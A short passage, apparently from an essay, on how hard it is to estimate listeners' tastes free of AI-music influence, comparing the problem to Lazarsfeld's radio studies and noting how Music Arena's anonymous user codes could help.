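Setting any such cap requires an estimate of what a person would have liked without hearing AI music. Lazarsfeld could no longer make the equivalent comparison for radio once nearly every home had one. Music Arena could help a little, because its anonymous user codes let researchers follow one person's votes over months, but researchers would still need to find similar people who hadn't been listening to AI music.
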